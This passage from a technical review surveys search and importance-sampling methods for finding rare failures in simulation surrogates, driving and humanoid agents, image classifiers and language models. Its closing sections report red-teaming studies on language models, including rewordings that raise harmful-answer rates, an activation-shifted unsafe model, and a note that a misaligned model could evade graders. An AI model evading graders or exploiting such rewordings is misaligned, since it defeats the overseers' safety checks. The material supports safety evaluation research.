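Ouyang and colleagues first tested this on a wave equation in which the wave speed halves at x = 0.7. With 200 solver runs, they used 120 for the initial set and 40 in each of two rounds. The error was up to 63% lower than with 200 random functions. With a total of 50 runs, it was only 23% lower. They suggest that the residual becomes a better guide as the training set grows. A barely trained network probably has large residuals almost everywhere, so they give little indication of which simulation would help most.

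More search steps didn't always help, as with the Poisson equation with varying conductivity. The 63% is relative to plain random sampling, so it includes the gain from screening the candidates as well as the gain from moving them.

The method reduced the error on a two-dimensional Burgers' equation by about 40%, with training sets of 600 to 3,000 simulations. Ouyang and colleagues tried choosing 10%, 20% or 40% of the training set this way, and 10% worked best in every setting. With 1,200 simulations, that means 1,080 random functions and 120 targeted ones. This fits their explanation that the network needs to learn the basics from random data before its residual is useful.

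Some surrogates have no usable residual. Sun's network for Burgers' equation returns the solution only at the final time, so it provides no time derivative to put into the equation. The average rate of change since the start can't replace that derivative, because the rate at the final time may be quite different.

The residual can also be a poor guide when it is available. Sun tested residual-guided attacks on Darcy flow, the steady flow of a fluid through porous ground. The input is a map of about 7,000 cells, each with a permeability of 3 or 12, and the attack could change up to 437 of them. Following the residual raised the model's mean squared error by 49%, while following the gradient of the true error raised it almost 12-fold.

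### Following the model–solver difference

Unlike the label of a slightly altered image, the correct output of a simulation changes with the input. Sun therefore distinguishes three things that an attack could maximise, where F is the model, G is the solver and δ is the change to the input x:

- L₁ = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the change in the model's output
- L₂ = ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖, the distance from the old correct answer
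- L₃ = ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖, the true error at the new input

Suppose the correct output is 3x and the model has learned this perfectly. Changing x from 1 to 2 changes the output from 3 to 6, so L₁ and L₂ are both 3. But the model has made no error, and training it to be less sensitive to x would make it less accurate.

To climb L₃, the search also needs to know how the solver's output changes with the input. The gradient of half the squared error is

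(DF − DG)ᵀ (F − G)

where DF and DG are the derivatives of the two outputs. If the model returns 2x and the correct output is 3x, the error has size x, so the search should increase x. At x = 1, the formula gives (2 − 3)(2 − 3) = 1, which points the right way. Leaving out the solver's derivative gives 2 × (2 − 3) = −2, which moves the input to where the error is smaller.

Something similar seems to have happened on Burgers' equation. The model's mean squared error, in units of 10⁻⁴, was 1.02 on average before the attacks. The table shows its value after attacks with three limits on the size of δ:

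| What the attack followed | Limit 0.125 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| L₂ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| L₃ without the solver's derivative | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Full L₃ | 1.28 | 2.73 | 7.09 |

The first three attacks slightly reduced the error they were supposed to increase. The full gradient isn't always the best choice, though. On the Navier–Stokes equations, with the largest limit, a version that left out some of the solver's derivatives did slightly better on average.

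Differentiating the solver takes a lot of time and memory because the calculation must go backwards through every time step. The Navier–Stokes solver runs for 4,000 steps, and storing the flow at every step uses about 1 GB per input. Sun estimates that adversarial training on 1,150 inputs would take 21 hours per epoch on one GPU, or 446 days for 500 epochs. Recomputing some steps instead of storing them uses less memory but makes each search slower.

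Many solvers don't provide derivatives. Estimating them by moving each of the 65,536 grid values up and down would take 131,072 solver runs per search step, or almost three days at 1.84 seconds per run.

### Keeping the inputs valid

Sun keeps the changed inputs valid in different ways for different equations. For Burgers' and Navier–Stokes, Sun mainly limits the overall size of δ. This gives smoother changes than limiting each grid value separately, so the changed inputs are more plausible as initial conditions. For Navier–Stokes, the changes also match at opposite edges, as the problem's periodic boundary requires.

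Darcy flow needs a different method because each cell's permeability must be either 3 or 12. To predict how much flipping a cell would raise the error, Sun multiplies the gradient at that cell by the change in permeability, which is 9 or −9. The attack flips the cells with the highest predictions, up to the limit, so the solver always receives a map of 3s and 12s.

A valid input can still be unusual. On the Burgers' and Navier–Stokes equations, the full attack produced input functions with visibly finer ripples than the other attacks did. RAMS would smooth such functions to resemble the training distribution, but Sun's attack has no equivalent step.

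### What retraining gained

In Sun's adversarial training, each batch consists of inputs attacked against the current model and labelled by the solver. A comparison run used random smooth changes, also with solver labels. The table shows relative L2 errors on Burgers' equation after about 7.4 hours of training for each method:

| Changes to the training inputs | Epochs | Original distribution | Average over 50 shifted sets |
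|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7,859 | 0.0016 | 0.037 |
| L₃ without the solver's derivative | 2,562 | 0.0024 | 0.040 |
| Full L₃ | 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.023 |

The 50 shifted sets contain rougher functions, wider ranges of values, mixtures of sine waves, a sawtooth and a square wave. Training with the full attack gave the lowest error on all of them, on average 38% lower than training with random changes. But on the original distribution, its error was almost three times as high. The attack without the solver's derivative did worse than random changes on both the shifted sets and the original distribution.

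The same trade-off appeared for Darcy flow. With equal training time, the average error on the shifted sets was about 0.052 with the full attack and 0.095 with random changes. On the original distribution, the errors were 0.040 and 0.025, compared with 0.0225 before this retraining, so the full attack made the model much less accurate on ordinary inputs. Sun trained only on attacked inputs, and keeping some unchanged inputs in each batch might have limited the loss of accuracy. The comparisons don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

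### Active learning and denoising

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) attacked a surrogate, a DeepONet that predicts the solution of Burgers' equation from the initial values at 64 points. The attack adds a bump of fixed width to those values and searches for the position and height that cause the most damage. It uses differential evolution, a gradient-free method that keeps a group of candidates, combines them into new ones and retains the improvements.

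Roy and colleagues' active learning starts with 50 simulations and adds about 20 per round until the training set has 600. Some of the new inputs have bumps where the attack found weaknesses, and the solver computes the correct answer for each of these inputs. The rest are ordinary smooth functions, whose minimum share starts at 40% and rises if the error on ordinary inputs gets more than 10% worse.

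They also tested a denoiser, a small network that compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers, reconstructs them and blends the result with the original values. The idea is that this removes artificial disturbances before they reach the surrogate. The table shows relative errors:

| Training data | Denoiser | Ordinary inputs | Under attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth functions | No | 3.27% | 12.15% | 15.42% |
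| 60% with random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% | 8.49% |
| Active learning | No | 1.69% | 1.74% | 3.42% |
| Smooth functions | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% | 5.22% |
| Active learning | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% | 2.04% |

Combining active learning with denoising reduced the sum by 87% compared with standard training. Active learning alone reduced it by 78%, and denoising alone by 66%. Roy and colleagues call the two methods synergistic, but they seem to partly fix the same problem, because adding the denoiser to active learning removed only 40% of the remaining error.

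The comparison with random bumps is the best test of the search itself, and there active learning's sum was 60% lower. But the active-learning models probably received more training. The other models trained for 200 epochs, while active learning added 100 epochs after each of about 28 rounds. If each round continued from the previous weights, the active-learning models processed about eight times as many training examples. That could explain why their error on ordinary inputs also fell by more than half.

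Each result comes from a single run, and the final test uses the same kind of bump as the training. The budget of 600 includes only the simulations in the training set. If the attacks during training compare the model with the solver, as the final test does, they need many more simulations.

Roy and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which adversarial search had a much clearer advantage over random changes. On surrogates for a heat exchanger with 102 inputs, attacks that changed fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Random changes of the same size almost never caused a failure.

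### Searching where models disagree

A neural network potential is a surrogate that predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from their positions. The true values come from quantum-mechanical calculations. Chemists often look for new training examples by simulating the molecule's motion with the surrogate, but these simulations mostly produce arrangements similar to those already in the training data.

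Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, searched for arrangements where several networks disagree. They trained a committee of networks on the same data and used σ², the variance of the predicted forces, as the uncertainty. Starting from a known arrangement X, they used gradient ascent to find a displacement δ of the atoms that maximises

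σ²(X + δ) · exp(−E(X + δ) / kT)

where E is the committee's average predicted energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The second factor is there because high-energy arrangements rarely occur. An arrangement with an energy of 2kT and a variance of 1 scores 0.14, while one with an energy of 10kT and a variance of 100 scores only 0.0045. Without this factor, the search would prefer the second.

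After the search, they group near-identical arrangements so that they don't label the same one repeatedly, and discard any arrangements where the variance is still low. They then compute the true energies and forces for the rest and retrain the committee.

They tested the method on an artificial energy surface with two basins, using training points from only one of them. The first committee predicted a single basin, but its networks' predictions differed around the second. The attacks found the second basin over several rounds. In more than 100 repetitions, random displacements gave a median error two to three times as high as the attacks did, even though they added more training points. Their median energy was also ten times as high, because many landed far outside the two basins.

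*Learning a reactive potential for silica-water through uncertainty attribution* (2024) used the same attack with three networks. Attacking a bulk material can only produce more arrangements of that material, but the training set consisted of small clusters of molecules, so the researchers calculated how much each atom contributed to the networks' disagreement.

### When the models agree and are wrong

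Disagreement is a useful signal only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. Suppose three networks predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at a point where the correct value is 5. Their variance is only 0.01, although their average is wrong by 4. At another point, they predict 1, 2 and 3, and the correct value is 2. The variance there is 1, but the average is right. The search would choose the second point and run the solver where the average needs no correction.

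The networks in a committee usually share their training data and often their architecture, so they can make the same mistake. Discarding arrangements for which their predictions have a low variance then removes the cases that would reveal that mistake.

The energy factor can hide failures in a similar way, because it uses the committee's own prediction. If the networks overestimate the energy of a second basin by 10 kT, the score there falls by a factor of about 22,000. A higher temperature in the formula would reduce this effect but let in more unrealistic arrangements.

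The residual has a similar weakness, because a network can satisfy an equation almost everywhere and still return the wrong solution. Running the solver on some randomly chosen inputs is a simple check on both signals. It can reveal common mistakes but may miss a small failure region.

### Inputs that may never occur

The worst input a search finds may be one the model will never receive in use. Retraining on such an input requires solver runs and may make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, as it did in Sun's experiments.

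Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often unusual inputs occur. For Burgers' equation, the full attack gives a lower average error than random changes only if more than about 18% of the inputs in use resemble the shifted sets. For Darcy flow, the threshold is about 25%. If a rare failure would have very serious consequences, the trade could be worthwhile at a much lower frequency.

The objection is weaker if someone might deliberately choose inputs that make the model fail. Even then, adversarial training doesn't always produce the safer model. Sun attacked the retrained models of Burgers' equation in seven ways, starting from inputs in the original distribution. Under the most damaging attack, the mean squared error was 14 × 10⁻⁶ for the adversarially trained model and 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the model trained on random changes. The attack only doubled the adversarially trained model's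 error, while it multiplied the other model's by about ten, but the adversarially trained model had started with an error ten times as high. When the attacks started from shifted inputs, the adversarially trained model had the lower error, 272 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 770 × 10⁻⁶.

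## Agents, classifiers and language models: finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

A surrogate's error is a number, so a search can increase it step by step. But a test of an agent often shows only whether it failed, such as whether a program driving a car hit a wall. Because one crash can be catastrophic, the tester usually also wants to know how often crashes will happen in ordinary use.

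### A yes-or-no failure has no slope

A pass-or-fail result is constant outside the failure region, so a gradient search has no slope to follow there. Subset simulation can't rank its samples either if they all pass.

A search needs a score that starts to rise before the failure happens. Sometimes the tester can directly measure a suitable score, such as the length of a language model's answer. Otherwise, the tester can train a second model to predict how likely each input is to cause a failure.

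### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained such a predictor for two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell. The tester could choose the track or pose, x, but not the random events that followed, so the same x could lead to a failure in one episode and not in the next. The predictor estimates

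f(x) = the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x

The predictor needs examples of failures to learn from, and the finished agents produced hardly any. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its training took just under 300,000 episodes, so testing it for as many episodes would have produced about three falls.

Agents fail much more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on starting conditions and outcomes recorded while the agent was still learning. They also gave the predictor an input indicating how far the agent's training had progressed. This method requires no new episodes because the records already exist.

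The method assumes that the early agents and the finished one fail in related ways. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) · h, where g(x) is the difficulty of the start x and h is the weakness of the agent. If the early agents fail 1,000 times as often, the predictor gets 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from. It will probably get h wrong for the finished agent, but this does little harm, because an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same number and doesn't change which starts look most dangerous. If the finished agent fails in an entirely new way, though, the predictor has no examples of that failure.

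### Finding one failure

Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of random starts, tested the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. With a perfect predictor, the fastest way to find a failure would be to test the start with the highest f(x) repeatedly, but a real predictor may be wrong about that start. Their method works like RAR with a pool of candidates, except that the predictor replaces the residual. It uses no gradient, and every start it tests comes from the ordinary distribution.

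The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure. Each entry is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying past failures | no gain | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

The savings in time were smaller, because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, random sampling took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the predictor took 70 minutes to train and 6 minutes to find one. That is about 61 times faster, rather than 3,000 times. Random sampling would still need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, by the 3/p rule, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training used.

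Replay, a simpler alternative, runs the finished agent from the starting conditions that made earlier versions fail, most recent first. It usually beat random sampling on the humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of its recorded failures and still fell from other poses, so replay alone would never have found a failure in it. Uesato and colleagues switched to random sampling once they had tried all the old cases. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures could occur under the test distribution, and none of them made the finished agents crash. Checking any retrained model only on the failures used to retrain it can likewise miss the failures that remain.

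### Weighting the episodes

The fraction of failures among these episodes isn't the failure rate, because the search favours dangerous starts. Importance weights, which DAS-R applies to its training loss, can correct for that. Let p(x) be the ordinary density of starts, q(x) the density from which the tester draws them, and C the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

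P_F = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

Averaging C · p(x)/q(x) over episodes drawn from q gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

The best q is the one that makes this estimate least noisy. Since C is 0 or 1, C² = C, and the average square of the weighted outcome is

∫ f(x) p(x)² / q(x) dx

The mean is P_F whatever q is, so the variance is lowest when this integral is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because q integrates to 1, the integral is at least (∫ √f(x) p(x) dx)². It reaches that minimum when

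q(x) ∝ √f(x) · p(x)

To sample from this density, Uesato and colleagues draw a start x from p, accept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again. Rejected starts take almost no time because only the predictor has to run.

If every start has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to f rather than its square root gives exactly the same variance as random sampling, because the integral equals P_F for both q ∝ f · p and q = p. Sampling in proportion to f runs too few episodes from starts that rarely fail, so the occasional failure there gets a very large weight.

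If each start either always fails or never does, f is 0 or 1, so the square root makes no difference and the best q is p restricted to the failure region. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that a single sample from this density would give the exact answer, since every weight equals P_F. But computing those weights requires already knowing P_F.

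### Why estimating a rate gains less

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| Task | Random sampling | Failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | about 200 times |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | about 15 times |
| Humanoid: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | about 3,000 times |
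| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

With random sampling on the humanoid, estimating the failure rate took about five times as many episodes as finding a failure. With the predictor, estimating the rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding a failure. A search can succeed by testing one kind of dangerous start, but estimating the rate requires counting every kind of failure, including those that are individually unlikely.

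Suppose the car crashes 25% of the time on the hardest 1% of tracks, and 0.25% of the time on the rest. Its overall crash rate is then about 0.5%, and half the crashes happen on ordinary tracks. Testing only hard tracks finds a crash in about 4 episodes, compared with about 200 for random sampling, but an estimate based only on those tracks would miss half the crashes. The best sampling distribution q draws 91% of its episodes from ordinary tracks, and needs about 60% as many episodes as random sampling for the same precision. The 2018 experiments reduced the number of episodes by more than this, so their failures must have been much more concentrated.

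Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor covered all the kinds of failure, since a neglected kind would have produced very large weights and large errors. They could check the accuracy because they had measured the true rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. A factor of three is a loose test, though, because an estimate that left out half of the failure probability would pass it. They report that the results weren't very sensitive to this tolerance.

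The weighted estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at even intervals during training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the researchers could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

### When the predictor is wrong

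If the predictor gives a very low probability to starts that do fail, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Suppose half of the failure probability comes from starts that are 1,000 times less likely under q than under p. Most runs will include no failures from those starts and return about half the true rate. When such a failure turns up, it gets a weight of 1,000. Sampling from a poor q can therefore give a noisier estimate than random sampling, as Renganathan and Booth warn. They mix some of the original density into q so that, with enough samples, the method explores the whole input domain.

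The predictor in the 2018 study had learned from weaker agents, so it tended to overestimate the chance of failure, which is the safer mistake. For the humanoid, the predictor's design also resulted in higher failure probabilities for poses unlike those in its training data.

As a further safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling alongside the weighted method. The tester uses the random-sampling estimate if random sampling finds several failures, and the weighted estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random sampling alone. The safeguard offers less protection when failures are very rare. The median humanoid agent's failure rate was 1 in 110,000, but 15,000 random episodes without a failure would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 5,000, so the tester would not notice if the weighted estimate were ten times too low.

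### Classifiers that are confident and wrong

For an image classifier, the expensive step is often asking a person for the correct label. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) uses an adversarial attack to choose which images to label. For each image, the attack looks for a small change that switches the classifier's answer. It needs only the classifier's answers to do this. The method compares the size of the change with the typical size for predictions made with the same confidence, and prioritises images that need unusually small changes for labelling. The altered images are used only to rank the originals, so any errors the person finds are on real images.

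They scored the search by dividing the number of errors found by the number that the classifier's confidence implies. A hundred predictions made with 90% confidence should contain ten errors, so finding 20 gives a ratio of 2. Their search found more errors than expected. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to other numerical data by training a substitute network to imitate the classifier and following the substitute's gradient. Such ratios don't measure the classifier's overall accuracy, which still requires labels for a random sample.

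### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a search can't move an input by 0.02 as PINN-PGD does. It can still use the gradient to choose which token to swap. If the program represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, the gradient with respect to that list roughly predicts how much each possible replacement would raise the score. This prediction assumes that the score changes linearly, but swapping a token is a large change, so the search has to run the model on the new text to check it.

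Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used such gradients to estimate how often random text makes a model choose a particular next token. They tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text. They measured the target tokens' probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model runs, so few that random sampling would almost always return zero.

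Two of their methods search for inputs that raise the target token's score, then apply importance weights. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability without searching for a failing input. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token, and it is reliable only if the two parts are close to independent.

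The two search methods had the lowest errors, followed by the decomposition, and all three beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that search would fail on a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible, even though the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random 256-bit numbers.

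Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and search looked worse. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule can't handle an estimate of zero. The true probabilities are unknown in a real application. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them. The decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

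Parulekar and Liu's own method is related to subset simulation and samples activations instead of text. Its graded score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, which distinguishes near misses from distant ones. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition's, but their errors varied more from token to token. The ranking of the two methods depended on which errors mattered most. The decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

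Both studies used models with at most four layers and text made of independently drawn tokens. Methods that sample or recombine activations are also limited because some of those activations may not correspond to any text.

### Rare answers from larger models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to whole answers from larger models. They scored each answer on a graded measure, such as its number of tokens, instead of a yes-or-no failure. To get inputs that can change gradually, they drew 200 random numbers from a Gaussian and used a second language model's numerical representation of its vocabulary to convert them into a 40-token prompt. The method needs only the prompts and answers, so it also works on commercial models.

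Eshra and colleagues looked for answers of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort. They raised the threshold from 492 tokens to 1,022, 2,243 and finally 6,000, and estimated the probability at 0.00023 using 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would produce about one such answer on average, too few for a useful estimate. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates agreed with random sampling, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

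The estimates depend heavily on how the prompts are made. One NVIDIA model generated more than 20,000 tokens on 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of prompts built from another model's. Neither figure measures how often this would happen with real users, because each prompt was 40 tokens generated from random numbers, and users don't write prompts like that.

### Asking the same question many times

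Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

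To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Uesato and colleagues used the same correction, but applied it to the starting conditions instead of the answers. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

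Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request slightly in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 versions. Ten thousand samples can't confirm a rate as low as 1 in 8 million, but a tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have called the request safe.

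### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Extrapolation can predict failures in a set of prompts much larger than the one tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's probability of producing a bad answer in a small test set, including prompts that had never produced one. They then forecast the highest such probability in a larger set.

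Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest probability is 10⁻⁴ and the highest is 10⁻³. Going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its size. They assume in their formula that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts does the same. The exponent would then be 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.69 for the worst of 100,000, a probability of about 2%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

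Forecasts made from 900 prompts estimated the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 prompts. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

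The forecast works only if the small set and the large one come from the same distribution. It will also miss a separate group of much worse prompts if the small set contains none of them.

### Graders that make mistakes

A program can check whether a simulated car has hit a wall, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave this to another language model. When failures are rare, even a small error rate in the grader can make the estimated failure rate far too high. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader flags all of these but also 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. The estimate will be about 11 times the true rate, and about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be harmless.

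When a grader flags a harmless answer by mistake, people can correct the error by reading the answer. Harmful answers that the grader misses are harder to find because they are among thousands of unflagged ones. Angell and colleagues note that their graders can make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that evade them. Simple rules can also misclassify answers. In the test with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a certain keyword, so a refusal that mentioned the word would count.

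A grader's mistakes matter more in adversarial search than in random sampling. Search selects for high scores, whether an answer is actually harmful or the grader has wrongly marked a harmless one as harmful. Random sampling finds these misgraded answers only as often as they naturally occur.

### From a found prompt to a frequency

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can also estimate a failure probability if the tester can calculate the importance weights. This requires knowing each prompt's probability under both the distribution the search samples from and the distribution that describes ordinary use. The tester knows both probabilities for random tokens, but usually knows neither for a prompt written by a person or another model.

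Without the weights, a search's result is hard to interpret whether or not it finds a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of prompt or stopping at a local maximum. A failure with a probability of one in a million per query would happen about 1,000 times a day in a model that answers a billion queries daily. A failure that depends on one exact string of 40 tokens might never happen by accident, but if someone publishes the string, the earlier probability may no longer be a good estimate of how often the failure happens.
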